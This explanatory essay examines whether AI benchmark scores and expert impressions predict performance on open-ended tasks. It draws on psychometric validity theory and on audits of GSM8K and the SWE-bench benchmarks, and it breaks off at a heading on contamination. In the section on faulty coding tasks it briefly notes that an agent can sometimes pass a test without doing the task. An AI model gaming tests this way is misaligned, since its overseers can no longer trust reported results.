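# Do benchmark scores and expert impressions measure how well AI solves open-ended problems?

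## What are benchmark scores and expert impressions supposed to tell us?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems today are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then respond to requests with text, code or actions on a computer. A company that releases a new model usually publishes a table of its benchmark scores, and people who have spent some time with the model publish their impressions. Much of what the public believes about what AI can do comes from these two sources.

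### One benchmark from end to end

GSM8K is a convenient example because it is simple and widely used by developers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of about 8,500 grade school math word problems, with roughly 1,000 reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In a typical problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The task is to find how many clips she sold altogether, which is 72.

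*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of math word problems, to show the parts of a benchmark. The ability being tested, which testers call the construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so the benchmark uses answering the word problems as a stand-in. A program scores the model by exact match, counting how often its final number is the same as the one in the answer key. The conclusion people draw about the model from that score is a separate step, which the program doesn't check.

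Exact match checks only the final number. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and these still earn the point. A correct solution can also lose the point if the answer key is wrong. In one of the three sample problems in their paper, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and gets 11, so the correct answer would be marked wrong.

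OpenAI announced in 2021 that its system had solved 55% of a set of test problems on which a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The company took this as progress but still described AI as weak at the kind of multistep reasoning that is easy for schoolchildren. Someone else could have concluded from the same two scores that the system nearly matched a ten-year-old. To reach 55%, the system wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and a second model picked the one it rated highest. With only one try per problem, the system would have scored lower.

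Scores on GSM8K then climbed quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reached 92.0% (cited in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, 2026), and by early 2025 the leading models scored about 95%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe this as typical of benchmarks. Models start below 50% and level off around 90 or 95%, and then the field declares the test "saturated" and moves on to a harder one. They found that about 5% of the GSM8K problems they examined were faulty, which left little room for improvement, but the faulty problems had also hidden real mistakes by the models.

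Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade school maths questions. They think part of the rise in scores from 55% to 95% is probably due to contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers had got into the models' training data. They also want a clearer argument than the benchmark provides when people extend the result from "maths problems" to "logical reasoning".

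### Open-ended tasks

Once GSM8K scores no longer distinguished OpenAI's models, the company began using the AIME in 2024, a contest exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. AIME problems are far harder than the GSM8K question about Natalia's clips, but they have the same form. Each problem includes everything the solver needs, the answer is a whole number, and anyone with the answer key can mark it in a second.

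A research manager might ask a colleague to plan a pilot experiment to see whether a shorter questionnaire would produce better data. "Better" could mean that more people finish it or that they answer more truthfully, and the manager may not have decided which. The planner has to interpret the goal, perhaps by finding out what decision depends on the result, and gather context that the request leaves out, such as last year's response rates, the budget, and whether anyone in the office has tried this before.

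The planner and whoever marks the plan both have to judge its quality without an answer key. Dozens of different plans would do, but a plan in which every sentence is true can still be worthless, for example because forty respondents are too few to reveal a difference of the expected size. Someone also has to decide when to stop. A contest solver is finished on reaching the numerical answer, but a pilot is supposed to be small, and past some point more work on it makes it worse.

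An open-ended task is one with many acceptable results, a partly unstated goal and no complete answer key. Open-endedness is separate from difficulty. A competent research assistant who could not solve any AIME problems might plan the pilot in an afternoon.

Problems can be open-ended to different degrees, and test-makers sometimes write open-ended questions without meaning to. In the reading comprehension tests that Vendrow and colleagues examined, up to 30% of the items were flawed, largely because the questions were open enough that nobody could list every acceptable answer. A very long task, on the other hand, can be fairly closed. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark on which a model has to write large software packages from scratch, but in a highly structured setting.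 Epoch AI says most benchmarking so far has used narrowly scoped tasks like fixing bugs and solving maths problems. The first of the group's nine questions is whether AI can go from those tasks to messier, open-ended ones.

### Three kinds of evidence, and who relies on them

GSM8K produces an automatic score. A program applies the scoring rule, so anyone can repeat the measurement over thousands of items with little effort. This requires a rule that a program can apply, and the questionnaire pilot has no such rule, or at least none that captures what makes the plan good.

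A person or another AI model (a model judge) therefore has to read the plan and grade it. The grade is a judgement of that particular piece of work. Graders often use a scale or a rubric, which is a written list of points the work should meet. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study that used a scale running up to 9. As of late 2025, AI models scored a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks. When success required a 9, for "superior" quality, their probability of success never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. The same piece of work can therefore count as a success for one employer and a failure for another, depending on the score each requires, which does not happen with an answer like 72 clips.

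An impression is a person's overall judgement of an AI's ability, formed by using the system or reading its output rather than by measuring an outcome. In November 2026 the writer and academic Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any mental work a person can). Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick had asked the model to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things. An impression like this can reflect qualities that no rubric lists, such as whether the model understood what the user wanted, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail at the same kind of request.

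AI laboratories use all of this evidence. According to Anka Reuel's talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, they use benchmark scores to guide decisions about training. They also use the scores to sell their products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model that fills in online forms and updates customer records, and cites a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as evidence. Laboratories gather more evidence for decisions about safety. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 covers evaluations under the company's own safety policy, an index of capability, and an assessment by METR, an outside evaluator (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

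Reuel notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk. Developers of models with that label face much heavier obligations. Some governments also collect their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, designed tasks that simulate activities common to many professions, so it could measure how much AI helps people at work.

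Buyers choosing a model can consult benchmark scores or expert impressions. eWeek's guide for companies, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, compares OpenAI's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with 70.2% for a rival, Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz, going by an overall sense of the models, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or very long tasks and says the ordinary Claude Opus 5.5 will do about as well for most other purposes. It is unclear how much buyers trust the scores. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks in decisions about adopting or developing models. Most were sceptical because they could not connect the test questions to what their customers needed.

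Forecasters care more about the trend in scores than about any single score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and watches its growth for signs that progress has sped up. It would also like tests of AI's ability to do AI research, to give early warning of systems that speed up their own development.

Different readers want to learn different things from the same benchmark score. Reuel gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported a score of 87% for an earlier model under the label "graduate level reasoning". A developer may want to know whether that label is accurate, one user whether the model can write a research paper, and another whether it can help with high school homework. The score might be decent evidence that the model can help with homework but almost none that it can write a research paper.

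### A puzzle, and two questions that people run together

As of late 2026, the evidence seems to conflict. Models top most of the benchmarks built for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the research-level tier of FrontierMath, a collection of new problems by expert mathematicians, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. AI systems have also proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that leading models still fall short on some ordinary office tasks, and that none met the standard for an employee when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work. We would expect a person who could do the mathematics to manage the office work after a week or two on the job.

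Discussion of this puzzle often turns into an argument about whether the models "really" reason. Fodor argues that they mostly rely on superficial heuristics. In his view, the FrontierMath problems may demand deep insight from a human solver, but it remains open whether they demand it from a language model. By contrast, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* presents puzzles in constructed languages as evidence that models do work with meaning, rather than stringing words together without any grasp of what they mean, as a "stochastic parrot" would. Both papers are skeptical of benchmark scores, and one can believe that models reason while still doubting that 92% on GSM8K shows it.

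Whether a score predicts what a system will do on new tasks is a different question from whether the system thinks. Fodor lists chess among the activities that take intelligence in people but that machines perform without general intelligence. Whether or not a chess program thinks, its record against past opponents is a very good guide to its next hundred games. Conversely, a system might reason in every sense a philosopher could ask for and still do badly on the questionnaire pilot because it never found out what the manager wanted.

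Whether a model reasons is related to how well it will do on new problems. If it had learned only the surface patterns of school maths problems, changing the wording or the numbers should lower its scores, and *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* cites earlier work in which controlled changes to GSM8K-style problems did lower them. This means that the published score overstates how well the model will do on slightly different problems, and a buyer can act on that without deciding whether the model reasons. Researchers can also trace some of the computations that lead to an answer, and their findings may suggest where the model will fail. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether those computations count as "reasoning", because that depends on how they define the word.

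The question that evidence can settle is whether a score predicts performance on tasks the system has not seen. To test this, someone states in advance what the score implies about that performance, runs the tasks, and counts the successes. This is easy for GSM8K because researchers can write new problems of the same kind. They have done so, and Bean and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly. The test is much harder for the pilot experiment because someone has to judge the plan and, ideally, carry it out.

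## How do educational and psychological testers decide what a score means?

Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, developed because schools, armies and employers needed to know what their test scores would predict. Its central concept is validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score.

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with an outside result, which testers call the criterion. An employer might ask job applicants to arrange wooden blocks, hire them all, and see a year later whether the high scorers do better work. The score only has to predict how well people do the job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that such an employer doesn't care whether anyone can arrange blocks.

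Often no single outcome is good enough to serve as the criterion. For example, nobody can name one event that settles whether a person is anxious or intelligent. Attributes like these are called constructs. One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is the "ability to plan experiments", which is roughly what the questionnaire pilot requires.

To show how a tester can defend a claim about a construct, they imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) The tester can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting them. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then has to check further predictions. If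 the test measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to people who know them, and the scores do correlate with such ratings. If it measures ambition, high scorers should have different career aims from other students, but the scores are almost unrelated to career aims. Anxiety is now the better explanation, although another study could still overturn it.

Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of predicted relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and some of the relations must involve things people can observe. Two researchers with different networks in mind may draw opposite conclusions from the same study. If one takes aggressiveness to mean physical assault and the other includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test measures what the second means also counts against it as a measure of what the first means. AI researchers have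 this problem with "reasoning." Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers moved around a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They showed almost no consensus on how to define reasoning.

A test can also become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's work. Expert impressions of AI could likewise serve as a rough first check on a benchmark that later proves better than the impressions. But trusting the benchmark over the experts would be justified only if it also predicted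 other things.

### Many kinds of evidence, one judgement

By the 1990s testers commonly spoke of content validity, criterion validity and construct validity as if a test could have one without the others. Samuel Messick rejected this division in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Three American organisations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME's *Testing Standards* page calls the gold standard for testing. The 2014 edition takes much the same view as Messick. Testers who follow it do not speak of "the validity of the test", because the same scores may support one interpretation but not another.

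One kind of evidence, called content evidence, concerns whether the items on a test cover the ability it is meant to measure. Testers often start by studying what people in a job do and which parts of the work matter most. A benchmark of "legal work" made up of multiple-choice questions about statutes would have weak content evidence, because lawyers also interview clients and draft contracts.

Criterion evidence links the score to a result outside the test. A company could run ten models on a customer service benchmark, let each one answer real enquiries for a month, and see whether the models with higher scores resolved more of them.

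Convergent evidence comes from a second test of the same ability that uses a different method. If the models that lead on a multiple-choice chemistry test fall behind when they have to write out their answers, at least one format is measuring something besides chemistry. Discriminant evidence comes from comparing scores with something testers expect to have little or no relation to them. If a model judge grades essays for originality and the grades rise with essay length, the grades may be measuring length.

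Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people use the scores. For example, AI laboratories that compete on olympiad problems may neglect other skills that reasoning requires. Testers disagree about whether such evidence belongs under validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, namely what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose.

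Messick counts a harmful consequence against validity only if it comes from a fault in the test. Suppose a company dismisses its translators because a model scored well on a translation benchmark. If the benchmark was accurate, the dismissals raise a question of social policy. If the benchmark left out contracts, which made up most of the translators' work, and the model mistranslates them, the harm is evidence that the company misread the score. Cizek and Messick would classify this evidence differently, but the company needs it either way.

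### Two ways a test goes wrong

A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Physics contest scores, for example, leave out the work of turning a vague situation into a solvable problem, though working physicists often face open-ended problems. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024 with students in the German Physics Olympiad, and both models did better on average. The problems were hard, but like AIME problems they included everything the solver needed.

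Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which testers call construct-irrelevant variance. These reasons may make a test too hard, as when poor readers lose points on a science test because they can't follow the questions. Similarly, a model loses a point if it writes "seventy-two" when the marking program accepts only "72". They may also make a test too easy. Messick's examples are a reading comprehension passage that some pupils already know and a sight-reading exam in which the musician has already practised the piece. A model gets the same advantage from contamination, when its training data includes the test questions.

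Whether something is irrelevant depends on what the tester claims to measure. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader ability that American maths teachers called "mathematical power". Similarly, many coding benchmarks require a model to use the command line. That skill is irrelevant if the benchmark is meant to measure understanding of algorithms, but relevant if it is meant to measure software engineering, because engineers have to use the command line every day.

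Both problems remain when tasks are realistic. A detailed simulation of an office may contain clues that the real office would lack, and the model may succeed by using them. Realistic tasks also take a long time to complete and grade, so testers can use only a few. Messick describes this as a conflict between depth and breadth. Testers might learn far more about each attempt from twenty research plans than from a thousand maths problems, but the average grade would depend heavily on which twenty projects they chose.

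### From a score to a decision in four steps

Messick's list of evidence gives testers no starting point. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed writing out the argument from the test responses to the final decision as a chain of inferences, then checking the assumptions behind each one. His chain usually has four inferences, although testers divide it differently. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), the argument for TOEFL, an English exam for students applying to universities abroad, has six.

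In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt Kane's approach to machine learning. In their four-step procedure, researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model scores 80% on a benchmark of 400 bugs from code repositories, which are stored collections of a project's code and its history. For each item the model receives the code as it was before the fix, along with a report describing the bug. It edits the code, and a program runs a set of automated tests on the result. A software manager reads the score and concludes that the model can maintain the company's software. Written out, the manager's argument is:

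1. Scoring: the edits that passed the tests really fixed the bugs, and the ones that failed did not.
2. Generalisation: the model would fix about 80% of other bugs of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: a model that fixes these bugs can also do the rest of the work of maintaining software.
4. Decision: it does this work well enough that the company should hand the work over.

The automated tests check only some of what the code should do, so an edit might pass by handling only the tested cases. A good edit might also fail because the tests expect a function name that isn't in the bug report. To check this link, experienced engineers could read all 400 edits without knowing which had passed. Suppose they reject 30 of the 320 that passed and accept 10 of the 80 that failed. The model would then have fixed 300 of the 400 bugs, or 75%. If the marking is badly wrong, the conclusion is unsupported,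 however good the evidence for the later links. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* makes this point about automated scoring of exams.

The total can mislead even when every answer is marked correctly. Messick made this point about one of Kane's examples, a test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus. Students can make up for weakness in skills the calculus course may require by scoring well on other algebra skills. Similarly, 80% could mean that the model fixes four out of five bugs of every type, or that it fixes all the simple ones and almost none that involve several parts of the program.

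Generalisation is partly statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for it. The test items must be independent of the model, so it can't have trained on them, they must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. If the 400 bugs met all three conditions, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. But the bugs might come from only ten projects, and a model that copes well with a project's code will probably fix many of its bugs, so the real margin would be wider. If the fixes have been public for years, the model may also have seen them in training. The laboratory can check for both problems by testing the model on bugs reported after its training ended, in projects outside the original ten.

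Testers use "generalisation" in a narrower sense than machine learning researchers, who use it for a model's ability to cope with new cases. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that for testers it refers to whether a result would hold up under other test conditions, much like the reproducibility of an experiment.

Most of the manager's conclusion depends on extrapolation. People who maintain software decide which bug reports matter, ask users what they saw, turn down features that would cause trouble later, and deal with the effects of last year's changes. The benchmark includes none of this. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word that applies to emeralds examined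 before a certain future date if they are green and to all others if they are blue. Both descriptions fit the emeralds examined so far, but they imply different colours for those not examined by that date. Likewise, "can maintain software" and "can fix a bug when someone has described it clearly" fit all 400 results equally well. Another 400 bugs of the same kind would not help the manager choose between these two descriptions.

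To get the evidence it needs, the company could give several models with different scores some real projects to maintain for six months, then count the outages and have engineers judge the state of the code. It should test the product it intends to buy, because the laboratory scored the model in a particular harness (the software, tools and budget it works with). Reynolds, for example, describes some legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations, or made-up information, because of how they had built them. When researchers tested the tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

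Even a model that does all of this fairly well might not be worth using, depending on how much harm its errors do and what the alternatives are. Suppose it gets 20 of every 100 fixes wrong and a reviewer catches 15 of them. The remaining five may be acceptable on a restaurant's website but would be alarming in an insulin pump. The benchmark can't show how many bad fixes a reviewer will catch, or whether an engineer would have fixed the bugs faster alone than by checking the model's work.

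Under the last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, a manager with just the score can claim only that the model's edits passed the tests for 80% of these bugs in this harness. With evidence for the first two links, the manager could extend the claim to real fixes of similar bugs. That might be enough for a manager who wants help with well-described bugs.

Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot make up for weakness elsewhere. Reynolds adds that pieces of evidence may each be strong and still not connect. One study might show that the benchmark score predicts how many new bugs a model will fix on its own. Another might show that engineers finish sooner when they work with a product built on the model. Both findings could be right, but the first would not support the second, because the second study measured a different system doing a different job. The company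 might reasonably act on the second study and ignore the benchmark.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies the four links to a scale of AI capability that was built from many benchmarks and used to adjust a price index for model quality. Scoring failed because, on six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked, models from different years performed differently even when the scale rated them as equally capable. This pattern is consistent with contamination. Generalisation was "not established". Extrapolation passed, partly because capability on the scale rose with release date, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models. That is weak evidence, because newer models would also score higher if they had seen more of the test questions. The scale also tracked two external criteria, which is better evidence.

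### A modest claim and an ambitious one

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim someone wants to make and work back to the evidence it needs. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct such as "mathematical reasoning", which can't. Then they ask whether the benchmark measured the same thing the claim is about. If not, the evidence may support the claim directly, or only by way of a construct.

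Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. They consider it reasonable to claim that the system will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook because, they say, olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. They consider the claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert much weaker, since human reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad results provide little evidence of these.

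Their reason for accepting the modest claim is questionable, because students can solve olympiad problems with secondary school mathematics. But anyone who doubts the claim can test it by giving the system a hundred textbook questions and counting the correct answers. The ambitious claim has no such test, so its defenders would have to say what expert reasoning consists of, show that the olympiad covers it, and show that the scores correlate with other signs of it and don't merely reflect something like practice on contest problems.

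AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, which is far better evidence of expert-level mathematics than any contest score. This doesn't make the earlier inference from olympiad results a good one, because a system that could never do research could have achieved the same results in 2025.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue against discarding a benchmark just because it doesn't support the broadest claim people attach to it. Olympiad accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning in general, but it can still support narrower claims. The same is true of the bug fixes. Their framework requires stronger evidence when the gap between evidence and claim is wider, but it can't provide a way to measure that gap, and two careful people may still disagree about how wide it is. A review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found widespread weaknesses in construct validity, so most benchmarks leave plenty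 of room for such disagreement.

### Do these methods transfer to AI?

Medical licensing exams consist largely of written questions, though doctors spend little of their day answering such questions. An exam like this can still be useful because the people who pass have usually spent years in medical school and on hospital wards. They can usually take a patient's history, remember what happened yesterday, and tell when they need help. The exam doesn't test all of these skills, but people who have the knowledge it does test tend to have them too.

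A language model can acquire the knowledge without training on a hospital ward. It may also have the skills the exam doesn't test, but a passing score is much weaker evidence of them than it is for a person, because the link between tested and untested skills was established in people. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation step relies on evidence from a different population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the more general objection that testers fit and validate a test on a defined group of people, and the scores may not mean the same thing outside that group. The paper calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait.

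Questionnaires about personality and attitudes are the clearest cases. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), an early argument for using psychometrics on AI, warned that changes too small to matter to a person, such as reversing the order of the questions, could substantially change a model's answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and concluded that nobody should assume tests made for people are valid for models. It recommended watching how models behave in tasks close to real use.

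Maths and coding tests are less exposed to this objection. A person who ticks "I am easily upset" is reporting on an inner life that a model may not have, but a model's bug fix can work whether or not the model has one. The objection still applies to what people infer from the results, especially about skills that nobody tested. Researchers can check whether skills go together across models, for instance with factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for common causes behind many scores. But even if one benchmark score predicts another, neither necessarily predicts a skill that no benchmark covers.

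Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, think the trouble starts earlier, with the averaging of answers into a score. An average makes sense as a measure of ability under what psychometricians call classical test theory, which describes a score as

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The theory assumes that the errors average to zero and are unrelated to ability. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for people, because a tired student may misread one question and guess another correctly, and over a long test such accidents roughly cancel out.

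Models, Jo and Wilson argue, violate the assumption systematically. Their answers shift with the phrasing of a question, with the settings that control how the model generates text, and with whatever else is in the conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each of these:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

For question *i*, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the phrasing, r(h) is the effect of the settings and g(c) is the effect of the context. These effects may not cancel out. Benchmarks usually include only one phrasing of each question. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in the benchmark's style of phrasing but would get 70% if the phrasings varied as widely as those of real users. Adding a thousand questions in the benchmark's style would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not move it toward 70%.

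Jo and Wilson conclude that evaluators should state their theory of capability before they interpret a score. They compare several theories without claiming to have the right one. These include item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. They show that the same benchmark results lead to different conclusions under different theories.

One reply is that Kane's method doesn't require any assumptions about human minds. The argument about the bug fixes depended on whether the marks were right, whether new bugs would give the same result, and what happened in real projects, not on what goes on inside an engineer or a model. Messick also allowed that scores may describe objects and institutions as well as people, and gave a school's dropout rate as an example. Jo and Wilson's complaint about phrasing is a doubt about the generalisation step in Kane's chain, and evaluators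 can test it by rewording the questions.

Timo Freiesleben, one of the two researchers who adapted Kane's procedure to machine learning, has since raised a different objection. As Reynolds reports it, the argument-based approach can't explain what a capability such as reasoning is, and researchers need a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described to do that. Reynolds answers that he can use the method without such an explanation. A law firm, for example, can find out whether its lawyers catch a research tool's errors without deciding whether the tool reasons. He agrees that anyone who claims a model reasons needs further evidence.

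This defence works well for a firm that can test the job it wants done. The firm still has to collect its evidence from AI systems, because the evidence that supports an exam for human lawyers doesn't apply to AI. The defence works less well for open-ended problems, which differ so much that a user will often bring the model something nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty for counsellors, who have to predict how a person will behave in situations where no test is known to correlate with behaviour. They concluded that these predictions need fairly general constructs. To judge whether a model that planned one pilot study well can plan a quite different one, a user also needs some idea of what the two tasks have in common.

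## How well are current benchmarks built as measuring instruments?

Benchmark makers could supply much of the evidence that Kane's method requires by defining the ability they want to test, choosing items that represent it, checking the marking and reporting a margin of error. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and recorded how often the makers had done these things.

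### How researchers build benchmarks

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, screened out papers that didn't fit, which left 522. A team of 29 experts divided those among themselves and kept 445. Bean and colleagues compared the model's screening with human decisions on 50 papers and found good but imperfect agreement, so the model may have excluded some relevant papers.

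Most papers had one main reviewer, but a random sample of 46 had two. Averaged over 30 questions, the agreement between the two came to a kappa of 0.524. For a question with *k* possible answers, the version of kappa they used is

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where *p* is the share of papers on which both reviewers chose the same answer. A value of 0 means they agreed no more often than if they had picked answers at random, and 1 means they always agreed. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers. The percentages in the review are therefore approximate, especially where reviewers had to use their judgement.

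Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they test. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of all the papers therefore have a widely agreed definition.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. Even that task is fairly closed, since a program can check the result. Another 28.5% used only artificial tasks, such as asking what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Many of the rest used exam-style questions or partly realistic tasks, like shopping on a mock website.

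Random sampling makes it easier to generalise from a score, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any, and at least 27% included items because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues cite the reuse of AIME problems as an example. Students sit that exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a score on them doesn't show how well a model would handle awkward numbers.

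Exact matching was by far the most common way to score answers. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used it at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. Only 13.0% used human ratings at all. These scoring choices help explain why so few tasks are open-ended.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These matter on a small test like the AIME, which has 30 problems a year. A model that solves 24 scores 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so another model that solves 26 might be no better.

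About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. The reviewers were generous, accepting even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, a comparison closer to the criterion evidence that psychological testers look for.

The review stops at 2024, so it misses the benchmarks for AI agents that came out in 2025 and 2026. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as widely used ones. A few of the most heavily used benchmarks could be much better than average, since more people have had reason to check them.

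### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench is a real counterpart of the bug-fixing benchmark in the software manager's example. It combines bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the tests that came with the projects' own fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely quoted scores on it in their launches.

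By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). If those 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84% on the full benchmark, barely above the best model's 80.9%.

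OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and this process identified 200 tasks as broken. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

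Most of the faults are of four types. Overly strict tests require details that aren't in the description. For example, one task in SWE-bench Verified is based on a bug report about a diagram tool that should read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. Underspecified prompts leave out part of the job. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the original developers had fixed three at once and the tests check all three. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

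Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading prompts make good work fail, which lowers scores. Low-coverage tests let bad work pass, which raises them. An agent can also sometimes pass without doing the task, and code that passes may still fall short of what a project's maintainers would accept. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. If ten good fixes fail and ten bad ones pass, the total score is correct even though twenty results are wrong.

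Both kinds of fault probably arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, rather than to judge every possible solution to the same problem.

The faults an audit finds depend on where the auditors look. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was much better suited to finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. In the second audit, the engineers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the AI agents did so in only 4.1%. OpenAI is also auditing tests of its own products, though Epoch AI agrees about the first benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, which its separate page labels "Flawed".

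The leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score is surprisingly high because, in an audit of the benchmark, engineers found roughly a quarter of the tasks to be broken in ways that should make good solutions fail. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 75%. Some are presumably unfair rather than impossible, and a model can pass them by correctly guessing what the tests check for. A model could also pass because it has seen the original fix.

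### Contamination

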